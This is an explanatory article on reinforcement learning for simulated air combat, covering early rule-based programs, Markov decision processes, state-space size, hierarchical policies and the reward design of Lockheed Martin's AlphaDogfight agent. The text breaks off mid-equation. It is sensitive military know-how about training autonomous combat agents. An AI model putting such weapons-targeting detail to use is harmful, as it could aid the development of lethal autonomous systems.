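# AI decision-making in simulated air-to-air combat: large state spaces, imperfect information and safety

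## Air combat in simulation and how a program learns it

Simulated air combat is a fight between computer models of aircraft, with a person or a program flying each side. Engineers use it to compare aircraft and weapons, air forces use it to train pilots, and researchers have tried since the 1950s to write programs that can win it. Many current programs are trained by reinforcement learning. They practise in the simulator by trial and error, and a training procedure adjusts them to collect more of a numerical reward. Some have since flown real fighter aircraft. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) notes that the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme aims to deploy more than a thousand autonomous drones alongside crewed fighters.

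An early simulated fight illustrates what such a program has to master. *An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin, Fogel and Phelps, 1975) describes a duel between two almost identical fighters, A and B, both flown by the same rule-based program. They start on parallel courses at 25,000 feet, two and a half miles apart. A turns towards B, B turns to meet it, and after 20 seconds they pass head-on, with A 40 knots faster. Both turn back, B at once and A about four seconds later. Neither can get behind the other, so for the next 70 seconds they weave across each other's path in what pilots call a scissors, a contest that the aircraft in front loses. By 84 seconds A has lost airspeed and has been slower to tighten its turn after each reversal, and it slides slightly ahead. At 104 seconds it dives to shake B off, but the dive makes it 130 knots faster than B and carries it further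 in front. B slows, drops in behind, and ends the fight at 176 seconds in a position that A cannot escape. A lost through a series of moves, in which its slow turns put it in front, being in front led it to dive, and the dive produced the extra speed that B used.

### Angles, distances and the weapon engagement zone

A fight like this takes place within visual range (WVR), where pilots can see each other. Radar and guided missiles later moved much of air combat beyond visual range (BVR). Pierron and Lahire write that at these distances, knowing more than the opponent matters as much as flying better. A BVR pilot often has only partial information about where the enemy is. Most of the programs in this section fight within visual range.

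Two angles and a distance describe most of what counts as advantage in a dogfight. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by a Lockheed Martin team that built an agent for the AlphaDogfight Trials (a 2020 tournament of simulated dogfights), uses the track angle and the adverse angle. The track angle is between the direction of an aircraft's nose and the line to the opponent. The adverse angle is between the opponent's tail and the line back to the aircraft. If both are zero, the aircraft is directly behind its opponent and pointing at it. If both are 180 degrees, the positions are reversed. If the track angle is zero and the adverse angle is 180 degrees, the two are nose to nose and either can shoot. Pilots speak of a "control zone" behind an aircraft, from which a competent pursuer is almost impossible to dislodge.

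The simulator also needs a rule for when a weapon works. In the trials this was the weapon engagement zone, a cone with an aperture of 2 degrees that extends from the aircraft's nose and covers distances from 500 to 3,000 feet. At its far end the cone is only about 100 feet across. No simulated bullets fly. Each aircraft starts with a health of 1, and an opponent inside the cone at a distance of *r* feet loses health at the rate

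damage per second = (3,000 − *r*) / 2,500.

An aircraft is therefore destroyed in one second at 500 feet, two seconds at 1,750 feet and five seconds at 2,500 feet. An aircraft also loses if it drops below 1,000 feet of altitude, and the fight is a draw if both survive for 300 seconds. The formula does not include the adverse angle, so a head-on shot does as much damage as one from behind. An agent trained under this rule has no reason to avoid head-on passes except the damage it takes in return.

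### States, actions and the discounted return

Reinforcement learning requires the fight to be described in terms of states, observations, actions, rewards and a policy. The state is everything true of the simulated world at a moment, and the observation is the part the agent receives. In the trials, the observation covered the agent's own fuel, thrust, control surfaces, position and motion, together with the opponent's position, velocity, attitude and health. An action is what the agent does next, which there meant setting the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second, or up to 15,000 times in a full-length fight. The reward is a number the simulator returns after each action. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and it is what training changes.

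Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, give the standard formal version, the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return *G* is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

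*G* = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can take a risky head-on shot now or turn for a better position. The shot brings rewards of 0.3, 0 and −0.2 over three steps, because the opponent ends up behind. The turn brings −0.1, 0 and 0.5. With γ = 0.9 the returns are

shot: 0.3 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × (−0.2) = 0.138

turn: −0.1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.305

and the turn is better. With γ = 0.5 the last reward counts for only a quarter of its value, the returns become 0.25 and 0.025, and the shot wins. The discount factor is thus part of the agent's tactics, even though it looks like a technical setting. Pope and colleagues used 0.99, which sounds patient. But at 50 actions per second a reward one second away keeps about 60% of its value, and a reward ten seconds away keeps less than 1%. A's mistakes in the NASA duel took more than a minute to show. This is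 one reason why designers add intermediate rewards for good positions, a practice known as reward shaping.

### How the policy improves

The policy is usually a neural network that takes observations as input and outputs control settings. It consists of layers of nodes, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights start at random, so the agent flies badly at first. After every action, the software records the observation, the action, the reward and the next observation. In the common actor-critic methods, a second network, the critic, learns from these records to predict the return. Its prediction for one moment should equal the reward just received plus γ times its prediction for the next moment, and training adjusts the critic's weights to reduce the difference. Training then adjusts the weights of the policy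 (the actor) to make actions with a better predicted return more likely. These steps repeat as the agent keeps flying. The agent must also keep trying actions that look worse, because it would otherwise never discover that some of them are better.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is on-policy, meaning that it learns from flights by the current policy and has to collect new ones after updating it. A bad update would also spoil the next batch of data, so PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy, meaning that it can also learn from flights by earlier versions of the policy, stored in a replay buffer. Pope and colleagues used a buffer of five million steps, about 28 hours of simulated flight, and drew 256 of them at random for each update. SAC also encourages exploration by maximising the expected sum of *r* + α*H*, where the entropy *H*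 measures how widely the policy spreads its choices over the possible actions and α sets the weight given to entropy. Pierron and Lahire credit PPO with simplicity and reliability and SAC with efficient use of data, so a slow, detailed simulator is a reason to choose SAC.

### Before deep reinforcement learning

In 1951 Rufus Isaacs, a game theorist at the RAND Corporation, wrote a paper called "Games of Pursuit". The Magnet's *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* retells its best-known puzzle, in which a driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an empty car park. The driver is faster, but the pedestrian can turn more tightly and can survive only by evading the car until rescue arrives. Isaacs's work grew into the theory of differential games, where equations describe how each player can move and a solution gives each side's best control against the other's best play. Such a solution is a stronger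 result than a learned policy can offer, because it holds against every possible opponent, but it is very hard to find. Analysts who applied the theory to fighters held both speeds constant and kept both aircraft in one plane, which reduces the fight to three numbers: range, bearing and relative heading. That model cannot represent the duel between A and B, which depended on changes of speed and a dive.

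NASA's Langley Research Center had a simulator with two 40-foot domes, one for each pilot. It wanted a program that could replace one of the pilots and fight the other in real time, always in the same way. Burgin and colleagues rejected game theory because the computers of the day could not finish the calculations in time. They also considered copying the textbook manoeuvres that pilots learn, but gave up because the instructions in manuals were too vague to program and pilots said that they rarely completed a textbook manoeuvre. For example, pilots were supposed to act "when it becomes apparent" that they could not stay inside the opponent's turn.

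The resulting program, Adaptive Maneuvering Logic, predicted the opponent's path by extending a curve through three of its past positions, typically by two to four seconds. It predicted where its own aircraft would be after each of several trial manoeuvres, and scored each outcome with 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the opponent was in front of it, whether it was behind the opponent, and whether the opponent was visible and within weapons range. Each yes added that question's weight, usually 1, to the score, and the program flew the manoeuvre with the highest total. To save computing time, it treated its own future path as an arc of a circle and ignored the effects of thrust and drag. People wrote the questions, which contained all of the program's tactical knowledge.

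In December 1973 an earlier version of the program, with 12 simpler questions, fought a Navy pilot who had flown some 150 missions over Vietnam. The winner of each fight was the side that spent longer in an advantageous position, and the program won nine, lost four and drew two. Five days later it beat a NASA engineer with long practice in the simulator by ten fights to three, with one draw. However, the first few fights against the Navy pilot were for familiarisation, and five of the 15 ended early because the pilot's aircraft went into a spin. The program's aircraft obeyed limits on performance, but Burgin and colleagues had not tried to model its handling, so the human may have had the harder aircraft to fly. This is unlikely to fully explain the program's success, because Hankins (1979), in *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations*, tested one version with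 a simple aerodynamic model and another with a very complete one, and both competed extremely well against highly trained US fighter pilots. Programs could beat experts in simulated dogfights about half a century ago, so a win of this kind is not in itself evidence of a recent breakthrough.

Hand-written knowledge remained the usual approach at NASA for some time. McManus and Goodrich (1990), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Based Tactical Guidance for Fighter Aircraft*, describe a second-generation program that used knowledge-based systems for the same task. The alternative was to let the program work out for itself how good each situation was. Dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman created in the 1950s, does this by solving

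*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of the expected value of [*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ*V*(*s*′)],

which means that a state is worth the reward of the best action plus the discounted worth of the state *s*′ to which it leads. Gorton and colleagues point out two obstacles. The method needs perfect knowledge of the transition and reward functions, and its cost grows so quickly with the number of state variables that it suits only trivial problems. Air combat is worse than most, since position and speed vary continuously, and Ma, Ma and Song (2014), in *A Case Study on Air Combat Decision Using Approximated Dynamic Programming*, give this as the difficulty for traditional methods.

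Approximate dynamic programming estimates the values from samples instead of computing each one exactly. McGrew, How and colleagues (2010) used it to learn a dogfighting policy without programming any tactics, and flew the result on very small aircraft in an indoor laboratory at MIT. They simplified the problem by having the aircraft fly level at a fixed speed and giving the learner a slight advantage in performance. Much of the success also came from human work on the features that described a situation to the algorithm. In a thesis on the method, McGrew reported that the algorithm could learn to exploit an opponent's way of manoeuvring. A policy learned this way may not work as well against a different opponent.

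ALPHA, from 2016, instead used fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the enemy is close" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A rule might read "if the enemy is in pursuit and close, jink". If "in pursuit" holds to degree 0.8 and "close" to degree 0.6, the whole condition holds to degree 0.6, the lower of the two. A standard fuzzy system needs so many rules that Ernest, Carroll and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control*, call it computationally intractable for air combat, both to build and to run. They arranged fuzzy systems in a tree, which simplifies the controller by restricting which facts a rule can combine. They left the details to a genetic algorithm, which breeds new controllers from the most successful ones. ALPHA defeated a graduate of the US Air Force's weapons school in simulation. Ernest and colleagues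 also see it as a strength that formal techniques can check such a controller against safety specifications, which is much harder with a large neural network.

Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks with many adjustable weights for the policy and the critic, removed several of these restrictions. It handles continuous states and actions, and it learns by practising in a simulator, without needing equations for the transition function. Pierron and Lahire counted three papers with both "reinforcement learning" and "air combat" in the title in 2017, 48 in 2023 and 38 in 2024. According to Pope and colleagues, many of the early papers also simplified the problem, either by using crude flight models or by having the agent choose from a short list of ready-made manoeuvres, 15 in one case. Their own agent directly set the control inputs of a detailed F-16 model, but it received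 exact data on its opponent's position and motion, which no pilot has in a real fight.

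## The size of the state and action spaces

The Lockheed Martin agent's observation contained about 40 numbers. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), a longer account of the same work, lists them. Eighteen describe the motion of the agent's own aircraft, with three each for position, velocity, acceleration, attitude (roll, pitch and yaw), and the rates and accelerations of those angles. Two more angles give the direction of the airflow relative to the aircraft, and a few readings cover its fuel and other systems. Another 13 describe the opponent, with three each for position, velocity, attitude and rates of rotation, and one for health.

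The list includes rates because positions alone do not determine what happens next. Two F-16s with the same position, speed and bank will soon be on different paths if one is rolling left and the other right. The list has no entry for ammunition, but with missiles it would need the number an aircraft has left, and each missile in the air would add its own distance, direction and speed.

Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, describe a missile fight with far fewer numbers. Two aircraft fight two others beyond visual range, in an area of 200 by 100 kilometres, and each carries four missiles. Each aircraft observes 19 numbers:

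| Part of the observation | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Own aircraft (8) | three position coordinates, speed, pitch, roll, yaw, missiles left |
| Nearest enemy (6) | distance, bearing, relative velocity, altitude difference, closing speed, aspect angle (which way the enemy points relative to the agent) |
| Nearest incoming missile (5) | distance, bearing, approach speed, altitude difference, and a yes-or-no flag for whether there is such a missile |

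The simplest way to store a policy is a table with one cell for each situation, where each cell holds the best action. If a table for this problem split each number's range into ten bins, one number would give ten cells, two would give 100, and 19 would give 10¹⁹. At one byte per cell, the table would fill ten million one-terabyte drives. Bellman called this growth, in which each added number multiplies the size of the table, the curse of dimensionality.

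The figure of 10¹⁹ is rough. It is too high because the missile count has only five possible values and the flag only two, which removes a factor of ten, and because many cells describe impossible situations, such as an altitude difference greater than the distance. But ten bins per quantity are far too coarse. They divide the battlefield into strips 20 kilometres deep and the compass into 36-degree sectors, while a gunfight under the AlphaDogfight rules depends on a cone 2 degrees wide. Doubling the number of bins for every quantity would multiply the table's size by 2¹⁹, or about 524,000.

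A neural network does not need a table because it uses the same weights for all situations. Pope and colleagues used a single hidden layer of 12,288 nodes for each low-level policy. With 40 inputs, such a layer has about half a million incoming weights, whereas a ten-bin table would have 10⁴⁰ cells. When training adjusts the weights for one situation, the output for similar situations changes too, so the agent does not have to visit each one. However, almost all situations remain unvisited, and the agent's behaviour in them is an extrapolation. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) reports training runs of about 22.5 million steps. If every step had landed in a different cell of the 19-number table, such a run would have visited one cell in 440 billion.

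### What relative coordinates gain and discard

The 19-number observation is small mainly because it describes the enemy and the missile relative to the agent. In map coordinates, the positions of two aircraft take six numbers. If both aircraft move 50 kilometres north, those numbers change although the fight does not, so the policy has to learn from experience that only the differences matter. Distance, bearing and altitude difference describe the same relation in three numbers that stay constant under such a shift, so what the agent learns in one part of the map applies in the others. Li and colleagues still kept the agent's own coordinates, which the policy needs because an aircraft that hits the edge of the battlefield counts as destroyed.

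The observation leaves out the teammate, the second enemy, any second missile, fuel and all rates of turn. If the nearest enemy is 40 kilometres ahead, its partner may be flying beside it, or may be 45 kilometres behind the agent and closing. The agent receives the same 19 numbers in both cases, so a policy that uses only those numbers must treat them alike, however long it trains. If the second enemy then becomes the nearer one, six of the numbers change suddenly. The win rate in training still settled at about 90%, so the compact description was good enough against the opponents used there, which included a rule-based program and earlier versions of the agent. It may not be good enough against a pair that deliberately uses the aircraft the agent cannot observe.

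Later in the same year, a group from the same institute put much of this information back. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *DRG-MAPPO*, use 10 numbers for the agent itself, 6 for each ally, 7 for each detected enemy and 5 for each incoming missile, so that the size of the observation is

10 + 6 × allies + 7 × enemies + 5 × missiles.

With two aircraft a side, this gives 30 numbers before anyone fires and 70 if all eight enemy missiles are in the air. With ten a side, it gives 134 before anyone fires.

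Designers disagree widely about how many numbers to use to describe a fight. In Sun and Tan's comparison of simulators, a one-against-one fight takes 15 or 21 numbers in Light Aircraft Game, 22 in B-ACE, 120 in their own BVR Sim and 600 in BVR Gym, which supplies an array of values over time. The difficulty of the fight depends on how many quantities can vary independently. Many of the extra numbers repeat or follow from others, so difficulty does not rise in proportion to the count.

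### Fifteen thousand decisions

The possible actions multiply in a similar way. In a full 300-second AlphaDogfight engagement, the agent makes 15,000 decisions, each of which sets four continuous controls. If each control had only ten settings, there would be 10,000 possible inputs per decision and 10⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of inputs in a full fight. The agent's policy picks one input at a time and never searches through these sequences, but each input changes the situation in which it picks the next.

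Small errors therefore accumulate. An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second with a heading error of one degree is 44 metres off its intended path after ten seconds, which is more than the full width of the AlphaDogfight weapon cone at its far end.

Flight is also nonlinear, so the effect of an error depends on what the aircraft is already doing, and an agent cannot learn one correction for a five-degree bank error and apply it everywhere. In a level turn, the wings must produce lift equal to the aircraft's weight divided by the cosine of the bank angle, and at a given speed the drag caused by lift grows with the square of the lift. If a pilot who intends to bank at 30 degrees banks at 35 and holds altitude, the lift rises by 6% and this drag by 12%. The same error from 75 to 80 degrees raises the lift by 49% and more than doubles this drag. The aircraft then loses speed, which reduces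 the lift its wings can produce for the next turn.

A policy's success can depend heavily on low-level control. In one experiment, Sun and Tan trained a policy on the F-16 that chose only changes of heading, altitude and speed and when to fire, and left the control surfaces to a conventional flight controller. They then used the policy to fly a simulated F-22 without further training. It won 80% of 960 fights against a rule-based opponent when the controller was tuned for the F-22, but none when the controller kept its F-16 settings.

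Learning is also slow because success is rare at first. Even at the right distance, an aircraft pointing in a random direction has its opponent inside a 2-degree cone only about once in 13,000 tries. Pope and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded only for damage may never receive any reward, and so never learn the task. In Li and colleagues' missile fights, the agent receives +1,000 for a win or −1,000 for a loss, which can come as late as 15 minutes after the start. Liu and colleagues compared several learning methods on a similar task, and all of them performed poorly for roughly the first 800 training fights. Early scores were heavily negative, mainly because of missile losses and aircraft repeatedly leaving the permitted area.

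Even after an agent's first win, it is hard to tell which decisions mattered, because a single result has to serve as feedback on thousands of decisions, most of which had little to do with it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Intermediate rewards and less frequent decisions both ease it. Sun and Tan's policy acts every 0.4 seconds, which would make 750 decisions in a 300-second fight, with 4,050 options (15 × 15 × 9 × 2) each time.

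### Steering and firing together

An agent that controls both steering and missile launches has a mixed action space. Steering is continuous and can be corrected a moment later, while a launch is a discrete choice that cannot be undone and uses up a limited supply. Many designs avoid the mixture. Li and colleagues make "launch missile" one of ten commands, alongside turns, climbs and dives, so a launch takes the place of a manoeuvre at that step. In Sun and Tan's simulator, the policy decides whether to fire, and ordinary code picks the target and the weapon.

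*Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* (Jung, Son and colleagues, 2026) combines continuous flight controls with discrete choices about weapons and countermeasures. Its F-16 agent acts ten times a second for up to three minutes, or 1,800 steps. At each step, the agent sets the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle, and chooses whether to do nothing, launch a missile, fire the gun or release a countermeasure. It has five missiles and five countermeasures. The simulator blocks a launch without a valid lock on the target, and a missile works only if the lock persists after firing.

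These rules make trial and error inefficient. While it holds a lock, an untrained policy that picks among the four options at random will use up its five missiles in about two seconds, and for the rest of the fight it can only learn how to act without them. The rules also make the value of a launch depend on how the agent flies afterwards, because a well-timed shot is wasted if the agent turns away and loses the lock. Several different manoeuvres may be good after the same launch, which is a further difficulty for a policy that spreads its steering around a single average. If breaking left and breaking right are equally good, such a policy may always choose the same one, or it may steer between them and fly straight.

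The method, called TART, splits the decision in two:

π(*d*, *c* | *s*, *q*) = π₁(*d* | *s*) × π₂(*c* | *s*, *d*, *q*)

The first part of the policy chooses the discrete option *d* from the state *s*. A network then summarises the recent states and that option, and the program replaces the summary with the closest entry *q* in the codebook, a short learned list in which each entry represents a kind of manoeuvre. The second part sets the continuous controls *c* from the state, the option and the entry. Training compares each summary with the steering that followed it and with steering from other moments and other flights, and adjusts the network until the true match scores highest. PPO trains both parts at the same time.

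Jung and colleagues compared TART with four earlier methods for mixed actions. In the easy scenario, the agent starts behind a scripted opponent. In the medium scenario, it meets a scripted opponent from a neutral start, and in the hard scenario, it faces an armed opponent trained by reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of fights in which the agent destroyed its opponent, averaged over five training runs.

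| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TART | 94.8 | 90.8 | 76.8 |
| HPPO | 87.8 | 76.2 | 65.4 |
| HyAR | 86.6 | 77.6 | 64.4 |
| PDQN | 81.2 | 74.2 | 57.2 |
| PADDPG | 79.6 | 68.6 | 61.8 |
| TART without the matching exercise | 92.4 | 87.0 | 73.6 |
| TART without the codebook | 91.8 | 89.8 | 70.8 |

TART beat the best earlier method by 7 to 13 points while using about as many missiles per kill, or fewer. It is less clear which part of the design produced the gain, because removing either component lowered the result by 1 to 6 points, about as much as results varied between training runs. The opponents also stayed fixed during training and testing, so the agent could adapt to their particular behavior. Firing a missile only reduced the number left in the budget by one and incurred a small penalty in the reward.

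### Teams

Adding aircraft enlarges the joint action space faster than the observation. Liu and colleagues give each aircraft 12 commands, so two aircraft have 12² = 144 joint actions, four have 20,736, and ten have about 62 billion. In practice each aircraft chooses its own command, so no network has to list the combinations. But the value of one aircraft's choice depends on what the others do, and they are learning too. Pierron and Lahire therefore describe the environment as non-stationary. A manoeuvre that worked because a teammate covered it may fail once the teammate learns to do something else.

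In team combat, credit has to be assigned across aircraft as well as across time. Suppose that all members of a team receive the same reward, so that an aircraft that contributed nothing is rewarded as much as the one that won the fight. Suppose also that each of the *N* aircraft adds independent noise of equal variance to that reward. If one aircraft finds a better manoeuvre that raises the average reward by *d*, the number of fights needed to detect the improvement grows in proportion to *N*/*d*². Detecting the same improvement therefore takes ten times as many fights with ten aircraft as with one.

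Separate rewards remove that noise but can discourage teamwork. Liu and colleagues show a fight in which one aircraft flies straight ahead to draw the enemy's fire while its partner attacks from the side. If each aircraft were rewarded only for its own kills, the decoy would earn nothing. The researchers therefore combine a shared reward for wins, kills and losses with an individual reward for each aircraft's position and exposure to missiles.

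The usual remedy is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the critic receives the state of the whole fight, so its predictions can account for teammates' positions and the threats to them. The difference between prediction and result is then a fairer measure of one aircraft's action. During execution, each aircraft uses only its own observation. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained independently did worse than agents with a shared critic. Their full method reached a peak win rate of 87% in training and averaged about 70% in a tournament against the other learned policies.

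The observation can also be kept the same size as the number of aircraft grows. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) splits decisions into two levels. The policies that steer the aircraft receive data on only the nearest enemy, and the upper policy that chooses between them receives data on the two nearest enemies and the nearest ally. After training with three aircraft a side, the upper policy won 90% of fights at that size, 87% with five a side and 83% with ten. The opposing aircraft used the same steering policies but switched between them at random, so these figures measure the benefit of switching well and give little indication of how the team would do against a coordinated enemy.

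### Training times and hardware

The longest published training times are several years old. According to Pierron and Lahire, the Lockheed Martin team, whose agent competed in 2020, used an Amazon cloud machine with 64 CPUs and eight V100 graphics processors. The low-level policies took nearly a month to train, and the network that chooses between them took up to a week. The CPUs were the bottleneck because they ran the flight model. Bae and colleagues (2023) took 18 to 21 days to train each type of agent on Xeon-class CPUs and RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards.

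Newer training times are shorter for a single policy, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. Selmonaj and colleagues used one 32-core CPU. A steering policy took about 10 hours at the first level of training and up to 30 at each of the three harder levels, so a policy that passes through all four needs up to 100 hours. They trained six steering policies, for two types of aircraft, and two upper-level policies at up to 30 hours each. Training the whole set one after another would still take up to 27 days.

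Larger teams also make each step slower to simulate. On a 16-core desktop processor, one copy of Sun and Tan's simulator ran 261 steps per second with one aircraft per side, 144 with two and 42 with eight. With two aircraft per side, a single copy would take about 44 hours to complete one of their training runs of 22.5 million steps.

The largest recent gain in simulation speed comes from moving the flight model onto the graphics processor, where thousands of simulated aircraft can fly at once. *FALCON-S* (2026) describes such a simulator, which runs 19.5 million steps a second, compared with 10,000 on a 16-core CPU. A policy for holding altitude completed 150 million training steps in under five minutes, and simulation took up less than a tenth of the training time. Even at the simulator's peak speed of 73.6 million steps a second, visiting each of the 10¹⁹ cells in the state space once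 would take about 4,300 years.

*FALCON-S* reports these speeds for flight control without an opponent, and holding altitude is much simpler than fighting. *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces AeroJAX, a dogfighting simulator written in JAX, a programming framework that can run on graphics processors. The simulator models drag, energy loss and a limited field of view for teams of aircraft. Missile combat may gain less from this approach because each launch adds another object and more sensor calculations to the simulation.

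## Hierarchical policies and reward design

In a full-length fight in the AlphaDogfight Trials, an agent makes 15,000 decisions that lead to a single result. Designers make it easier to learn from that result in two main ways. In a hierarchical policy, a high-level policy periodically chooses among several low-level policies, each of which flies the aircraft in its own style. Reward shaping gives the agent intermediate rewards during the fight. Lockheed Martin's tournament agent and a later Swiss system for team combat use both methods, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

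### Skills as options

Researchers usually describe a skill formally as an option. As Pierron and Lahire explain, an option consists of an initiation set (the states in which it may start), a policy that acts while it runs, and a termination condition that determines when it stops. The high-level policy picks an option, waits for it to end and picks again. If option *o* starts in state *s*, runs for *k* steps and ends in state *s*′, its value is

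*Q*(*s*, *o*) = expected value of [*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹*r*ₖ₋₁ + γᵏ*V*(*s*′)].

This is Bellman's equation with a stretch of flying in place of a single action. Because *k* can vary, the result is a semi-Markov decision process.

Lockheed Martin's agent, PHANG-MAN, uses a simple hierarchy. It has three low-level policies that set the controls 50 times a second, and a selector that chooses among them ten times a second, or 3,000 times in a full fight. The selector can choose any of the three in any state. Because it makes decisions less often than the low-level policies, it also discounts future rewards more slowly. Pope and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 at both levels, so a reward ten seconds away keeps 37% of its value for the selector but less than 1% for the low-level policies.

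Making decisions at fixed intervals is convenient, but the best moment to change tactics may fall between two decisions. Pierron and Lahire describe ENACTIVE, an algorithm for missile combat that also learns when to make its next decision.

### PHANG-MAN's policies and their rewards

Each of PHANG-MAN's low-level policies can fight a whole duel alone, whereas in many hierarchical systems each handles one part of a task. The control-zone policy manoeuvres behind the opponent and stays there. The two shooter policies point the aircraft's nose at the opponent from any side, including head-on. The aggressive shooter favours close shots, which do more damage, while the conservative shooter gives near and far shots equal weight and evades more readily.

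These styles come from the rewards and the starting positions in training fights. The table gives the approximate reward at each decision, where θ is the track angle (the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent) divided by 180 degrees.

| Reward term | Control zone | Aggressive shooter | Conservative shooter | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position relative to opponent | +1 to −1 | none | none | none |
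| Closing in from behind | closing speed in feet per second ÷ 500, less at short range | none | none | none |
| Pointing away from opponent | none | −θ^(4/9) | −θ^(4/9) | −θ |
| Own gun on target | 3 | 3.7 near 1,200 ft, 2.2 near 2,700 ft | 3 | 5 |
| Opponent's gun on target | −3 | −3.9 near 600 ft, −2.2 near 3,500 ft | −3 | −5 |
| Flying too low (half the penalty at 1,300 ft) | up to −4 | up to −4 | up to −4 | up to −4 |
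| Too close behind opponent | up to −2 | none | none | none |

The position term shows how much tactical judgement a short equation can hold. It is

(θ − 2) × *S* − θ + 1,

where *S* is a smooth switch that is close to 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and close to 1 when it is in front. Behind the opponent, the expression reduces to 1 − θ, which is 1 if the agent points straight at its target and 0 if it points directly away. In front, it is −1 wherever the agent points. A head-on pass with perfect aim therefore costs the control-zone policy as much position reward as having an enemy on its tail.

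The shooters' rewards have no such term, so they don't favor an attack from behind. The exponent of 4/9 makes the last few degrees of aim count for more. An error of 18 degrees brings a penalty of 0.36, compared with 0.1 if the penalty were proportional to the angle.

Retired fighter pilots helped design the control-zone reward, and the team adjusted the equations after experts watched recordings of the policies. NASA's 1970s program also relied on hand-written scoring, but PHANG-MAN learned to fly in ways that scored well.

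The team trained the three low-level policies separately and froze their weights before training the selector. If these policies had kept changing, the selector's earlier training data would no longer have matched their behavior.

Pope and colleagues tested 13 versions of the agent in 100 fights against each of three opponents, two of which were the shooter policies flying alone. The version that went to the tournament won 62 and lost 26 against the conservative shooter, and won 65 and lost 16 against the aggressive one. Because both shooters were also components of the agent, these results measure fairly directly what the selector adds. They overstate its contribution somewhat, because the selector had trained against opponents that included individual low-level policies, and because the shooters had trained mostly from positions where one aircraft already had the other in its sights, which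 prepared them poorly for a whole fight. The first version, which had only two low-level policies, won 49 and lost 42 against the conservative shooter, so adding a selector does not guarantee a large gain.

To test reward shaping at the upper level, the team trained one selector with only the two gun terms and no penalty for poor aim or low flying. Against the three opponents combined, it won 91 more fights than it lost. Two later selectors with the same low-level policies and all four terms won 119 and 126 more fights than they lost, although the team had also changed the starting positions. The extra terms probably helped, but the selector could learn without them. The low-level policies already brought the opponent into the gun's cone fairly often, so the gun reward was no longer rare.

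### Why more shots did less damage

PHANG-MAN finished second in the tournament, behind the agent of a company called Heron Systems. In the final, it landed 7% more shots than Heron's agent and lost. The explanation lies in the simulator's damage rule, under which an aircraft under fire from *r* feet away loses health at (3,000 − *r*) / 2,500 per second:

at 800 feet: (3,000 − 800) / 2,500 = 0.88

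at 2,000 feet: (3,000 − 2,000) / 2,500 = 0.4

A second of fire at 800 feet does more than twice the damage of a second at 2,000 feet. An agent that took 7% more shots of equal length, but fired only from 2,000 feet, would do 0.43 units of damage for every 0.88 done by an opponent firing only from 800 feet. To match that opponent's damage with 7% more shots, the agent would have to fire from 944 feet or closer.

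Most of these fights were decided by a head-on exchange of fire. The distance between two aircraft is the same for both, so the agents' average firing distances can differ only if they fire at different moments. According to Pope and colleagues, PHANG-MAN broke off its attack inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept approaching. At a constant closing speed, the aircraft spend 12% of the time in which guns work between 800 and 500 feet, but 23% of the possible damage comes from that range. Heron's agent usually won with very little health left, so a difference in damage of this size could have decided many of the fights.

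Pope and colleagues suspect that a training shortcut taught the agent to break off. The shooter policies' training fights often ended moments after the first hit, sometimes after a single step, which left few examples of gunfire to learn from, so the team gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. If two aircraft approach each other at 500 knots each and one keeps its gun on target throughout, the pass removes about 74% of the other's health under the tournament's rules, but 7% with tenfold health. No single pass could decide such a training fight, so it made sense to give up a few hits for a better position afterwards. In the tournament, the same habit led the agent to give away fights it had nearly won.

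The agent also could not detect when a fight was nearly won, because the team left the opponent's health out of the policies' inputs, even though the simulator supplied it. The agent received no reward for finishing off an opponent either.

The team did not test its suspicion by retraining with normal health, and its reward equations suggest another cause. The reward for having the gun on target contains the factor

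1 / (1 + e^((1,000 − *r*)/50)),

which is almost 1 at 1,200 feet, one half at 1,000 feet and 0.018 at 800 feet. The penalty for being in the opponent's sights stays at full strength down to about 500 feet. When two aircraft fire at each other head-on at 2,000 feet, the selector receives +5 and −5, which cancel out. At 800 feet it receives +0.09 and −5. The simulator treats both aircraft equally at either distance. On these equations, an agent that breaks off at about 800 feet is doing what its reward favours, and normal health in training might not have cured the habit.

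### A commander for a team

Selmonaj and colleagues built the Swiss system for fights between teams of F-16s and A-4 Skyhawks, an older and slower jet. Its low-level policies engage, attack or defend, and a commander policy chooses one for each aircraft. An option ends when an aircraft is lost or after at most 15 low-level steps.

The engage policy learns to get behind an enemy and point at it. Its positive reward depends on four factors, each between 0 and 1:

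*A* = exp(−(*a*/10°)²)

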